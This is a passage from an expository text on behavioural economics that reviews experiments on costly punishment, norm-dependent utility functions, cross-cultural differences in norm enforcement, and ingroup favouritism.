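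The label "deterrent" is also questionable, because the players met only once and a victim who wanted pure retribution against deliberate thieves would make the same twelve decisions as one who wanted to teach them a lesson. Still, the study shows that few people punish every deliberate theft, whatever their motive for punishing. It also found somewhat more self-knowledge than Crockett and colleagues did, since people who said they wanted equal payoffs, or wanted to punish anyone who harmed others, were more likely to act that way.

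### The price of punishment

If people weigh punishment against money, they should buy less of it when it costs more, as they do with most goods. Anderson and Putterman (2003), in *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand*, tested this with 216 students in groups of three. Each student had ten experimental dollars to keep or contribute to a common fund, which paid each of the three 60 cents for every dollar contributed. Each dollar contributed therefore cost the giver 40 cents and raised the group's total earnings by 80 cents. Students then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce the others' earnings, at a price that changed at random from round to round. They played five rounds and never played with the same person twice.

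When punishment was free, students took an average of more than three dollars from each of the other members of their group. They took 1.95 dollars when each dollar taken cost them 5 cents, 0.49 when it cost 60 cents and 0.38 when it cost 120 cents. Even when punishment was free, students mainly punished people who had contributed less than the others, so most did not harm people merely because it cost nothing.

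At 120 cents, punishment cost the punisher more than it cost the target. Fourteen of the 72 students who faced this price paid it, in 23 of 144 decisions. In 17 of those 23 decisions, the target had contributed no more than the punisher and was therefore at least as rich before the punishment. Paying 1.20 to take 1.00 from such a person leaves the punisher further behind, so it never raises the punisher's utility under the Fehr–Schmidt function. It can under a retributive utility function if R is above 1.2.

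*The demand for punishment* (Carpenter 2006) used a wider range of prices, from a quarter of a unit to four units for each unit destroyed. The 72 students played fifteen rounds in groups of four that changed every round, and each student could see and punish only one other member. With other influences held constant, a 1 per cent rise in the price reduced the amount of punishment by 0.79 per cent. Changes in the punisher's income had no significant effect.

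Carpenter also sorted the students by their conduct. About 31 per cent contributed generously and punished those who did not, and he calls them principled cooperators. Another 32 per cent contributed little but punished others for doing the same. A 1 per cent price rise reduced punishment by 1.03 per cent in this second group but by only 0.34 per cent among the principled cooperators, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Carpenter infers that the principled cooperators were following a norm and gave little thought to the cost. There were only 22 of them, however, so the study could easily have missed a real response to price. In the sessions where the price rose over time, nobody punished in the last three rounds, when the price had reached four, so even principled cooperators apparently stop punishing when the price is high enough.

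Both experiments also provide evidence about deterrence. In Anderson and Putterman's last round, reforming a free rider could not benefit any later group in the experiment, yet students punished about as much as before. In Carpenter's experiment, students who were punished did not contribute more in the next round, yet the others kept punishing. He thinks the players must have noticed that punishment was not working. Even in a last round, someone could still hope to improve a free rider's conduct outside the laboratory. Hidden punishment excludes that possibility.

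### Are such preferences consistent?

Demand that falls with price is compatible with a utility function but does not show that one exists. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) reports a stricter test, applied to generosity. In it, 176 economics students each divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous recipient eight or eleven times, with tokens worth different amounts to the student and the recipient.

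Suppose a student in such a test has 60 tokens, each worth two points to her if she keeps it or one point to the recipient if she gives it away. She keeps ten, so she gets 20 points and the recipient gets 50. She then has another 60 tokens, each worth one point to her or two to the recipient. This time she keeps fifty, so she gets 50 points and the recipient gets 20. Each time, she could have chosen the other division and had tokens left over. If she prefers more points for both of them to fewer, no utility function over the two payoffs fits both choices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, the "GARP" of the title, rules out such reversals and longer cycles of the same sort.

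Only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the consistency axioms that Andreoni and Miller checked, and three did so by more than a small margin. The test was fairly demanding, since 78 per cent of simulated students who chose at random violated the axioms with eight decisions, and 95 per cent did with eleven. Some students' choices fitted a simple utility function exactly: 40 always kept everything, 25 always equalised the payoffs, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever got more points from them.

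One session also included choices closer to punishment. The experimenters fixed how many points each person would have, for instance 10 for the student and 130 for the recipient, and the student chose how much each point was worth, from zero to ten cents. A student who chose six cents instead of ten gave up 40 cents of her own to take 5.20 dollars from the recipient. In this session, 23 per cent of students were willing to give up money this way, and their choices were also orderly enough to fit a utility function.

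These results are good evidence that a taste for giving, or even for reducing someone else's payoff, can be consistent. They don't test the independence axiom, because the students chose between fixed divisions rather than lotteries over them. The recipients were also strangers who had done nothing, and preferences over the two payoffs may no longer be stable when the other person has acted.

### Why intentions matter

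Whether responders reject an unequal offer in an ultimatum game depends partly on what else the proposer could have offered. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) used "mini-ultimatum games", in which the proposer can choose only between a few fixed offers, and varied the alternatives to an offer of two points out of ten. Responders rejected this offer more often when the proposer could have made a more generous one than when he had no choice or could only have been less generous. Responders who cared only about the payoffs would have treated the offer the same way in each case.

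If we describe the outcomes only as amounts of money, a responder who rejects the eight–two split in one game and accepts it in the other prefers both players getting nothing to the split, and also prefers the split to both getting nothing. No utility function over those outcomes can fit both choices. The two games differ in the options the proposer had, and so in what the responder can infer about him from his offer. Her own options are the same in both games, so this is not menu dependence in the usual sense, where adding or removing an option changes how the chooser ranks the others.

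People respond to outcomes as well as intentions. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) describes an experiment in which a random device sometimes made the first player's decision. People rewarded good treatment and punished bad treatment much less when it came from the device, but most still responded somewhat.

### Utility that depends on beliefs

An intention depends partly on what a person expects to happen, so a theory of intentions must include beliefs. In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which a player's utility can depend on what everyone does and on her own beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. Matthew Rabin used this framework in 1993 to model fairness between two people who choose at the same time, and Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended the idea in 2004 to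 people who move in turn.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's function for two people is, in essence,

U = own payoff + r × (kindness to the other) × (the other's perceived kindness)

The number r measures how strongly a person reciprocates. Kindness is the payoff one person means to give another minus a fair reference payoff, which is roughly halfway between the most and the least he could have given. When the other person seems unkind, the last factor is negative, so harming him raises the punisher's utility.

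Suppose the proposer offers 2 points when he could have offered 5. If the responder thinks he expected her to accept, she believes he meant to give her 2. The halfway point between the two offers is 3.5, so his kindness is −1.5. If she rejects, she loses 2 points and he loses 8. She gains 8 × 1.5 × r = 12r from harming him, so she rejects if r is above 1/6. If his only alternative was to offer nothing, the halfway point is 1 and his kindness is +1, so she accepts. If he had no alternative, his kindness is 0 and she also accepts.

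Even when the money and the alternatives stay the same, her decision can depend on what she thinks he expected her to do. Suppose she thinks he expected her to reject two and accept five. He then meant her to end up with nothing when he could have given her five, so his kindness is −2.5, and she rejects if r is above 1/10. If r is between 1/10 and 1/6, she does whatever she thinks he expected. Accepting and rejecting are both stable in that range, because each confirms the expectation that led to it.

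Part of expected utility theory still applies, because once her beliefs are fixed, she weighs the possibilities by their probabilities. If she thinks it equally likely that he expected acceptance and rejection, his average kindness is −2, and she rejects if r is above 1/8. Geanakoplos and his colleagues also proved that, as long as utility varies continuously with beliefs, these games have equilibria, in which everyone's choices are best given their beliefs and all the beliefs are correct.

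But independence can fail if the outcomes include only what physically happens. For example, suppose someone likes flowers more when they surprise her. She values them at 2 − p, where p is the probability she gave to getting them, and values chocolates at 0.75 whether she expected them or not. A half chance of flowers is worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, the same as chocolates for certain. Independence requires her to remain indifferent if we halve both probabilities. But she would then prefer the flowers, because a quarter chance of them is worth 0.25 × 1.75, or about 0.44, while a half chance of chocolates is worth only about 0.38. We could count "flowers she did not expect" as a separate outcome, but nobody could offer her that outcome for certain, so we could not measure its utility by comparing it with gambles.

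### What the bystander repays

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's utility function gives the bystander in the dictator game no reason to punish, because the dictator cannot change her 50 points and so his kindness to her is zero. The general version, which allows more players, gives her no reason either, because it only adds up how each other player has treated her.

An obvious fix is to let the bystander respond to how kind the dictator is to the recipient. He could have given up to 50 points, so if kindness is measured from the halfway point of 25, giving nothing has a kindness of −25. A bystander with a large enough r will then pay to harm him. This also fits Crockett and colleagues' finding that unharmed punishers spent more when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had, even when they punished in secret.

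Intentions alone do not explain punishment in the prisoner's dilemma, where bystanders punished a defector much more heavily if his partner had cooperated than if both had defected. Elster points out that the players chose at the same time, so a defector could not know whether his partner would cooperate. Two defectors with the same expectations had the same intentions, and if only intentions mattered they should have received the same punishment. Elster thinks it makes no moral sense to blame one of them more because he happened to meet a cooperator. He suggests that people may bring into the laboratory a reaction that suits everyday dealings, where one person often sees what the other has done before choosing.

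Another explanation is that bystanders care about both the intention and the result. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) came to a similar view about people repaying kind or unkind treatment. Only models that combined intentions and payoffs fit their data.

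## Can a utility function contain a social norm?

How responders treat an offer depends on what else the proposer could have offered. A chooser's own alternatives can also affect her choice, even when nobody has treated her well or badly. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, found this among students at the University of Maryland. The dictator and the recipient each received 5 dollars. The dictator then received another 5 and could pass any part of it to the recipient. In some versions, he could also take money from the recipient. Each student took part in only one version.

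| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Could also take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Could also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |

If a dictator with outcome-based preferences prefers giving 2 dollars to giving nothing, he should still prefer it when he could also take a dollar. He may switch to the new option of taking, but he has no reason to switch from giving to keeping. The share of dictators who neither give nor take should therefore not rise. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, report that only 20 per cent took the dollar, which leaves about 45 per cent who neither gave nor took, up from 29 per cent when taking was not an option. With so few dictators, this rise could be due to chance, but Nicholas Bardsley in 2008 and Alexander Cappelen and others in 2013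 obtained similar results.

Some dictators also pay to avoid the game. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes offered dictators 9 dollars to leave a 10-dollar game. Some accepted, although they could have stayed and kept all 10. The recipient gets nothing whether the dictator leaves or keeps everything, so no outcome-based utility function that rises with the dictator's own payoff fits this choice.

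### The same payoffs in different words

Wording can change behaviour even when the options stay the same. Capraro and colleagues review many examples. How often people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether the experimenter calls it the "community game" or the "Wall Street game". In another experiment, each participant chose between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. More people chose the larger total when it was labelled "more generous", and more chose the equal division when it was labelled "more fair".

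The name of a prisoner's dilemma may change what the players expect of each other, and that could matter even to someone who cares only about payoffs. Such a change in expectations can't explain the three-person result, because only one person decides.

Lying raises a similar difficulty. In some experiments, a person can raise her own payoff and another player's by the same amount if she misreports a fact. Every outcome-based model reviewed in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) predicts that everyone will lie, but a significant proportion of people tell the truth.

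Capraro and colleagues blame these failures on outcome-based utility and defend expected-utility maximisation. Replacing maximisation with another decision rule would not help. A dictator faces no uncertainty, for example, so the option that minimises his regret is also the one with the highest utility. More generally, any rule that uses only payoffs must predict the same choice under two sets of instructions that describe the same payoffs. Limited ability to calculate does not explain the failures either, since any dictator can see which transfer leaves him with the most money. Capraro and colleagues conclude that utility must also depend on the language that describes the actions, especially when that language raises moral concerns.

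### The last apple

Amartya Sen had described a choice like that of List's dictators years earlier. A dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket. She takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. We can see what goes wrong in four steps:

1. From a menu of apple A, apple B and nothing, she chooses apple A.
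2. We remove apple B. Apple A and nothing are both still available.
3. A condition called contraction consistency requires anyone who chooses an option from a large menu to choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. She should therefore choose apple A.
4. She chooses nothing.

The guest's first choice requires apple A to have a higher utility than nothing, and her second requires the opposite. This is menu dependence, because removing apple B reversed her ranking of the other two options. The four axioms of expected utility theory assume a single ranking of lotteries that stays the same whatever the menu. If her outcomes are just "an apple" and "nothing", she has no such ranking.

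*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives an example with the same structure. Someone chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies on hearing that chocolate mousse is also available. He seems confused, whereas the guest seems polite. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that we can never judge whether a person is consistent from her choices alone, without knowing something else such as her objectives, her values or the norms she follows.

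List's explanation of his results is similar. When a dictator can only give, giving nothing is the most selfish thing he can do. If he can also take money, giving nothing shows some restraint, and he may feel entitled to make that choice.

### Adding appropriateness to utility

If people care about how appropriate an act is, we can add a term for it. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, use this function:

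U = V(own payoff) + k × N(act)

V is the value of the money to the person. N is the act's social appropriateness, from −1 for an act that everyone considers very inappropriate to 1 for one that everyone considers very appropriate. The weight k measures how much the person cares about social appropriateness. N depends on the act itself, so two acts with the same payoffs can have different utilities.

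We need to know N before we can use the function to make predictions. Krupka and Weber asked 199 people to read descriptions of dictator games and rate every possible act on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They then drew one act at random and paid a bonus of 5 or 10 dollars to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session, so a rater who saw nothing wrong with keeping all the money still had a reason to report what she thought others would say. Krupka and Weber scored the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and used the average score for each act as N.

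They then tested the function on two games with the same eleven possible divisions of 10 dollars. In the standard game the dictator starts with all the money. In the "bully" game each player starts with 5 dollars, and the dictator can give or take. The table shows some of the ratings.

| Final division (dictator, recipient) | N in the standard game | N in the bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
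| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The raters thought it worse to take 3 dollars than to give only 2, although both acts lead to the same division. The function therefore predicts more equal splits in the bully game than in the standard game. It also predicts that dictators who keep over half will be more likely to keep everything in the bully game, because the raters saw a smaller difference in appropriateness there between keeping everything and keeping somewhat less.

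Both predictions held in a new group of 106 dictators. Leaving aside the few who gave away more than half, 17 per cent chose the equal split in the standard game and 37 per cent in the bully game. Among those who kept more than half, 40 per cent left the recipient with nothing in the standard game and 52 per cent in the bully game. However, Capraro and colleagues cite four other studies in which dictators were not more generous when they had to take.

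From these choices, Krupka and Weber estimated that people would give up about 5.66 dollars to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. They got 5.68 dollars when they repeated the estimate for an experiment by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber, in which dictators could skip the game and leave with all 10 dollars without the recipient hearing of it. Raters gave skipping the game a score of −0.07, against −0.82 for playing and keeping everything, which helps explain why most dictators skipped it. For List's game, which involved half as much money, the estimate was 2.67 dollars. When Krupka and Weber used the weights from their own experiment to predict List's results, they got the direction of the change right but overestimated how fairly people would behave.

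### One person, two menus

Krupka and Weber's ratings for List's game show how the same person can give money on one menu and keep it all on another. Raters scored keeping all 5 dollars at −0.75 when dictators could only give, but at −0.26 when they could also take a dollar. Suppose giving half scores 0.9 on both menus and taking a dollar scores −0.9. Suppose also that the dictator values money at one unit per dollar, has a k of 2, and considers only these three acts.

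| Act | Money | N, giving only | U, giving only | N, taking allowed | U, taking allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $2.50 | 2.50 | 0.90 | **4.30** | 0.90 | 4.30 |
| Keep $5 | 5.00 | −0.75 | 3.50 | −0.26 | **4.48** |
| Take $1 | 6.00 | not available | not available | −0.90 | 4.20 |

He gives half on the first menu and keeps everything on the second, although his k and his taste for money have not changed. Anyone with a k between about 1.6 and 2.1 does the same. People who care more about appropriateness give on both menus, and people who care less take the dollar when the menu allows it.

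The dictator violates contraction consistency, as the guest does, if we describe these acts only by their payoffs. But a single function ranks them all if we describe each act by both its payoff and its appropriateness. This redescription is modest, and the dictator's choices could contradict it, because other people rated the acts' appropriateness.

The example doesn't show that he satisfies the axioms for lotteries, because no act in it has an uncertain result. To extend the function to risky choices, we would need to know how appropriate it is to let chance decide, which the ratings don't cover.

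### Whose norm, and how much weight?

The weight k can also come from a separate test. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov measure it by asking people to obey a pointless rule at a cost to themselves, such as waiting at red lights on a computer screen while their earnings fall. Obeying the rule helps nobody, so a dislike of inequality or a concern for others cannot explain their obedience. Capraro and Perc report that people who follow such rules also give more in dictator games. *A Theory of Injunctive Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2021) reports that they also demand higher offers in ultimatum games. A willingness to follow rules may thus contribute to both generosity and punishment.

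Capraro and Perc doubt that N should measure social approval. They think people in anonymous experiments mainly follow personal norms, their own standards of right and wrong. They cite a study in which Arthur Schram and Gary Charness gave dictators advice about what others considered appropriate. The advice made dictators more generous only when their choices were public. If Capraro and Perc are right, the ratings predict behaviour because most people share the standards of their group, and the function contains a personal conviction.

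There is better evidence that the ratings reflect what a group thinks. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings from dictators, recipients and uninvolved people, and the rater's role made no difference. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, applied the method to tipping and punctuality, where norms differ between countries. Krupka and Weber report that foreign-born students in the United States gave different answers depending on whether they were trying to match American students or people from their home country. Students reporting only their own opinions would have given the same answers both times.

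### Deriving the norm from the menu

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov object that if researchers measure norms afresh in each situation, the norms can vary in any way. They propose calculating N from the available payoffs instead. For each possible outcome, they calculate a person's dissatisfaction by taking every alternative that would have given that person more and adding up the differences. They then add up everyone's dissatisfaction. The outcome with the lowest total is the most appropriate and scores 1, and the one with the highest total scores −1.

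When two people divide a fixed sum and the possible transfers are evenly spaced, the most appropriate transfer is always the middle one. In List's game, that is 2.50 dollars if the dictator can only give, 2 dollars if he can also take 1 dollar, and zero if he can take up to 5 dollars. The theory predicts that generosity will fall as the options for taking increase, and it did. Many dictators took far more than is appropriate under the theory, which Kimbrough and Vostroknutov attribute to people with a low k.

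But the theory has trouble with other results. In its basic form it depends only on final payoffs, so it predicts the same norm for Krupka and Weber's standard and bully games, although raters judged them differently. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov can account for this by giving extra weight to losses of money that a person already owns, and they insist that researchers fix such weights in advance. The calculation doesn't depend on wording, so the theory can't explain why labels such as "more fair" matter.

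The Zurich experiment is another problem for the formula. Bystanders could punish a dictator who had 100 points and could give 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 of them to a recipient. If he gives 20, he could have had 10 or 20 points more, and the recipient could have had 10, 20 or 30 more, so their total dissatisfaction is 30 + 60 = 90. A transfer of 30 also produces 90. An equal split produces 150, because the dictator could have had 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points more, and a transfer of 0 produces the same total for the recipient. Applied to these six transfers alone, the formula therefore implies that sharing equally is as inappropriate as sharing nothing. Yet bystanders punished transfers of 30 and 40 and almost never punished an equal split. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also use a version based on the logarithm of the payoffs, so that a point matters more to someone who has little. This version makes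 30 the most appropriate transfer, which is still too low.

### Punishment in different societies

A norm-based function should also be able to represent people who live by different norms. *Cross-societal variation in norm enforcement systems* (Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues, 2024) reviews 28 studies that compared punishment in at least two societies. In one of these studies, Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2006) ran ultimatum games and third-party punishment games in 15 societies. In every society, some people paid to punish unfair offers, both as victims and as bystanders, and more did so as the offers became more unequal. But the review also cites detailed case studies of societies where bystanders rarely or never punish.

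Henrich and Henrich's *Fairness Without Punishment* examines two villages with about 210 inhabitants on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The villagers grow yams and manioc, fish, and have few opportunities for paid work. The researchers ran the same games with students at Emory University in Atlanta.

| | Fijian villagers | Emory students |
|---|---|---|
| Average transfer, dictator game | 35% | 32% |
| Average offer, ultimatum game | 39% | 41% |
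| Average transfer, third-party punishment game | 27% | 27% |
| Responders who rejected an offer of nothing | 29% | 100% |
| Bystanders who punished a transfer of nothing | about 30% | 55% |

The villagers were about as generous as the students but much less willing to punish, so they did not need to be generous to avoid rejection. A proposer would have earned most by offering 10 per cent in Fiji and 30 per cent at Emory.

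The Fehr–Schmidt function, in which *a* measures the dislike of being behind and *b* the dislike of being ahead, can't account for this combination. Anyone with *a* above zero would reject an offer of nothing, because rejection costs her nothing and removes the inequality. The 71 per cent of villagers who accepted such offers must therefore have an *a* of zero. The function does not allow *b* to exceed *a*, so their *b* must be zero too, and they would give nothing as dictators. The other 29 per cent would give half at most, so the average transfer would be no more than about 15 per cent, but it was 35 per cent.

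A norm-based function can fit these results if sharing is highly appropriate in the villages and punishing a selfish person is not. Villagers also rejected some very generous offers. One in five turned down the whole sum, whereas no Emory student rejected an offer above 40 per cent.

In some societies people punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) had groups in 16 industrialised societies play a game in which members could contribute to a common fund and then punish each other. Molho and colleagues report that people in all the societies spent similar amounts on punishing low contributors. Punishment of high contributors, known as antisocial punishment, varied greatly between societies.

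We could also fit the punishment of generous contributors by supposing that some societies consider it inappropriate to stand out. But the punishment alone isn't evidence of such a norm, because the punishers may have been taking revenge on people they suspected of punishing them. Molho and colleagues note that punishment can start cycles of revenge. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how people in each society rate the punishment of a generous contributor.

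### Explanation or record?

If we infer the norm term N from what people do, it only records their behaviour. We would say that the Fijian villagers seldom punish because they consider punishment inappropriate, but our only evidence for that view would be that they seldom punish. We could fit such a function to any society, but it would not predict how people behave in the next one we studied.

Krupka and Weber avoid this circularity because their raters were not the people who made the choices. If the raters were simply reporting what they expected people to do, they must have expected nearly everyone to split the money equally, which most dictators do not do. With ratings from one group and weights from another, the function can be used to predict a third group's behaviour, and the prediction can be wrong. That is enough to call the function an explanation of why dictators give more in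 one game than in another, though it does not explain why the ratings differ between societies.

Researchers have looked for reasons in community size, trade, the rule of law and how people get their food. Molho and colleagues find this work hard to combine because each study tends to test only a few factors. Within the Fijian villages, Henrich and Henrich found that age, sex, education, income, wealth and household size did not consistently predict how people played.

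Societies might also differ without having different utility functions. In La Ferrara, Lim and Viviano (2026), in *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities*, the utility of following a norm has a part that depends on how many other people follow it:

U = d + s × (share of people who follow the norm) + individual differences

Here d is what the practice is worth in itself, and s is the reward for conforming or the penalty for not conforming. If d is −1 and s is 2, a typical person follows the norm when more than half the population does. Two societies with the same d and s can therefore settle on opposite practices, with most people in each doing what is best for them given what the others do.

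La Ferrara, Lim and Viviano estimated a fuller version of this model from household surveys in Sierra Leone and Nigeria. It covers pairs of norms, since following one may make another more or less attractive. They found that female genital cutting and child marriage strongly reinforce each other in Sierra Leone, where cutting is part of an adolescent initiation that people see as a step towards marriage. The link is weaker in Nigeria, where girls are cut much younger. In their simulations for Sierra Leone, a policy that made cutting less attractive also reduced child marriage considerably, while a policy aimed at child marriage had much less effect on either practice.

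La Ferrara and colleagues infer these utilities from behaviour, separately for each country, so the estimates partly reflect what families did. The policy simulations also predict what families would do in circumstances the surveys did not cover. If governments try such policies and both practices decline as predicted, that will be evidence that the norm terms describe something that influences people's choices.

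## What explains cooperation with outsiders?

Many norms apply only within a group. Someone who would never cheat a neighbour may see nothing wrong in cheating a traveller. The outcome-based models described earlier can't represent this, because they treat everyone alike. The simplest remedy is to give the partner's payoff a weight that depends on the partner's group:

U = own payoff + w × partner's payoff

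Suppose that a woman can give up 1 unit of payoff to give her partner 3. If w is the weight she puts on her partner's payoff, helping changes her utility by 3w − 1, so she helps if w is above one third. If w is 0.5 for members of her own group and 0.2 for outsiders, helping a member of her group raises her utility by 0.5 and helping an outsider lowers it by 0.4. She favours her own group but still values outsiders' gains, so she would give up 1 unit to give an outsider 6.

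Preferences that give outsiders less weight than group members can satisfy all four expected-utility axioms, since an outcome may include the group each person belongs to. The weights describe how much someone cares about other people. Whether outsiders ought to count for less is a separate, moral question.

Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, estimated weights like these for groups they created in the laboratory, with one weight for participants earning more than their partner and another for those earning less. Participants earning more cared 47 per cent more about an insider's payoff than about an outsider's, and those earning less showed 93 per cent less envy towards an insider than towards an outsider.

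Putting 47 per cent more weight on an insider's payoff than on an outsider's can decide whether someone helps. Suppose a person who is ahead puts a weight of 0.2 on an outsider's payoff and 0.8 on her own. For an insider, the weights would be about 0.29 and 0.71. Relative to her own payoff, the outsider's counts for 0.25 and the insider's for about 0.42. If helping meant giving up one third of what the other person gained, she would help the insider but not the outsider.

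Participants were also 19 per cent more likely to reward an insider than an outsider for good behaviour, and 13 per cent less likely to punish an insider for bad behaviour. A utility function that gives each group's payoffs a single weight can't represent this, because the weight doesn't change with how people behave.

### The same choices from different beliefs

A person can favour insiders even if she cares equally about everyone. Suppose a second woman gives everyone a weight of 0.2 but thinks that insiders are more likely to repay her. Let q be the amount by which her help raises the probability that the partner will later help her on the same terms. That later help would give her 3 and cost the partner 1, so it is worth 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 to her. Helping therefore changes her expected utility by 2.8q − 0.4, and she helps if q is above one seventh.

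A third woman doesn't expect her help to influence anyone, but she cares more about people she thinks will help her anyway. Her weight on a partner is 0.6 times the probability that the partner helps. With suitable beliefs, all three women behave alike.

| | Insiders | Outsiders | Value of helping an insider | Value of helping an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal concern | w = 0.5 | w = 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
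| Equal concern, hopes for repayment | w = 0.2, q = 0.32 | w = 0.2, q = 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Cares about those who help | expects help from 5 in 6 | expects help from 1 in 3 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

We can't tell the women apart by watching whom they help, and changing the benefit of help hardly makes it easier. The first and third women help an insider if the benefit is above 2, and the second does so if it is above about 2.05. All three help an outsider if it is above 5.

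Asking people what they expect would reveal more, but it would not establish whether their expectations cause their favouritism. Someone who favours insiders may assume that other insiders do the same, in which case her expectations result from her favouritism.

Mistaken beliefs can also produce favouritism. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019) describes a simulation in which players with arbitrary group labels play prisoner's dilemmas, learn from experience how likely others are to cooperate, and maximise expected utility. If the players see outsiders as more alike than they are, this bias alone makes them strongly favour their own group. After meeting one uncooperative outsider, a biased player thinks worse of all the others. The simulation shows that beliefs alone could explain favouritism, but only experiments can show whether they actually cause it.

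### Changing what the partner knows

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues changed people's expectations without changing anyone's group. In some games, both players know each other's group. In others, the participant knows that her partner is an insider, but the partner does not know her group, so she has no reason to expect special treatment. If she simply gives insiders a higher weight, she should favour this partner as much as one who knows her group.

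Yamagishi and Mifune (2009), in *Social exchange and solidarity*, used this method with 133 first-year students at Hokkaido University in Japan. In single-sex sessions, the students were placed in a "Klee" or a "Kandinsky" group according to which painter they preferred. Each student played six games, each with a new partner. In each game, the student received 100 yen and could give any part of it to the partner, who received double that amount. The partner had the same choice. Students didn't learn what their partners had done until all six games were over.

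The next table shows results for games in which the players knew each other's group. The figures are in yen, relative to games in which the partner's group was unknown.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from an insider | +12.8 | +12.2 |
| Expected from an outsider | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Gave to an insider | +14.3 | +10.2 |
| Gave to an outsider | +1.6 | +0.2 |

When the partner did not know the student's group, students expected the same from insiders and outsiders. Women gave both the same amount, which a fixed weight for insiders can't explain. Expectations can't explain why men still gave more to insiders. In an earlier experiment with groups of both sexes, Jin and Yamagishi found that favouritism disappeared in this condition.

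Yamagishi and Mifune conclude that men have a special tendency to show solidarity with their group. They may be right, but the evidence for a difference between the sexes is modest. Withholding the information led to a statistically significant reduction in favouritism among women but not among men, which does not establish that the two reductions differ.

It is also unclear why the women's expectations mattered. The games gave partners no chance to repay, so a woman who understood this had no selfish reason to give. She may have been like the third woman in the example, who cares about people she expects to help her. Yamagishi and Mifune prefer the explanation that people in groups act by default as though their reputation were at stake. Missing a chance to be selfish usually hurts a person less than losing a good reputation, so the habit is sensible even if it sometimes leads to pointless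 generosity. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues (2026) still described the role of expectations in favouritism as "elusive" in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*.

### Do people want to harm outsiders?

In 2007 Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed a theory of parochial altruism, in which generosity within groups and hostility between them evolved together because neither would have survived alone. If people today have inherited both, the weight they put on outsiders should be negative.

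Among the Hokkaido students, neither men nor women gave significantly less to outsiders than to people whose group they did not know. If generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders came from the same motive, students who gave more to insiders should also have given less to outsiders. Instead, they tended to give more to outsiders too, although among men the link was negligible when both players knew each other's group. Yamagishi and Mifune also cite an experiment by Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv in which men could reduce the other group's payoff at no extra cost, and almost none did.

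These groups had existed for less than an hour and had no quarrel with each other, so the results are weak evidence about groups with a history of conflict. But they show that people can favour their own group without being hostile to outsiders.

### Punishment across group lines

In *Parochial altruism in humans*, Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) studied third-party punishment with two real groups, the Wolimbka and Ngenika clans of Papua New Guinea. They used a version of the Zurich dictator game. The dictator could give away any of his 10 kina (the national currency), and the bystander could spend 1 or 2 of her 5 kina on punishment at the same three-for-one rate. The players knew which clan the others belonged to but not who they were, and the researchers varied which of the three players shared a clan.

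Bystanders protected victims in their own clan much more than victims in the other clan, whichever clan the dictator came from. Dictators expected leniency from bystanders in their own clan, and they broke the sharing norm more often when the bystander belonged to their clan.

A group-dependent weight on the dictator's payoff does not produce this pattern. If the weight is positive, the bystander never punishes. If it is negative for outsiders, she may punish an outsider, but her choice does not depend on whom he has wronged. The actual bystanders based their choices on the victim's clan, even though the victim gained nothing from the punishment.

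We can represent this if R, the value of retribution in the earlier formula, depends on the victim. Taking one kina from the dictator costs the bystander a third of a kina, so if R is 0.5 when he has wronged an insider and 0.2 when he has wronged an outsider, she punishes only on behalf of her own clan. A wish to deter people from mistreating her clan would have the same effect, and the experiment can't separate the two motives.

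The bystanders' behaviour also differs from that of Chen and Li's laboratory participants, who were more lenient towards misbehaving insiders. In Chen and Li's experiment the punisher had been the offender's partner, whereas the clan bystanders were judging how the offender had treated someone else. A model that covers both cases needs to include the punisher's relationship to the victim as well as to the offender.

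### Favouritism in 42 nations

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest experiment on this question. In December 2018, 18,411 people each made twelve decisions online. In each decision, they had 10 units and could give any number to a new partner, who received double that amount and had the same choice. The partner came from the participant's own country, another country or an unspecified one. Each unit represented two and a half minutes' pay at the country's average wage, but for most people the money was hypothetical. The researchers paid some participants in Brazil, India and Poland real money, and this did not significantly change the results.

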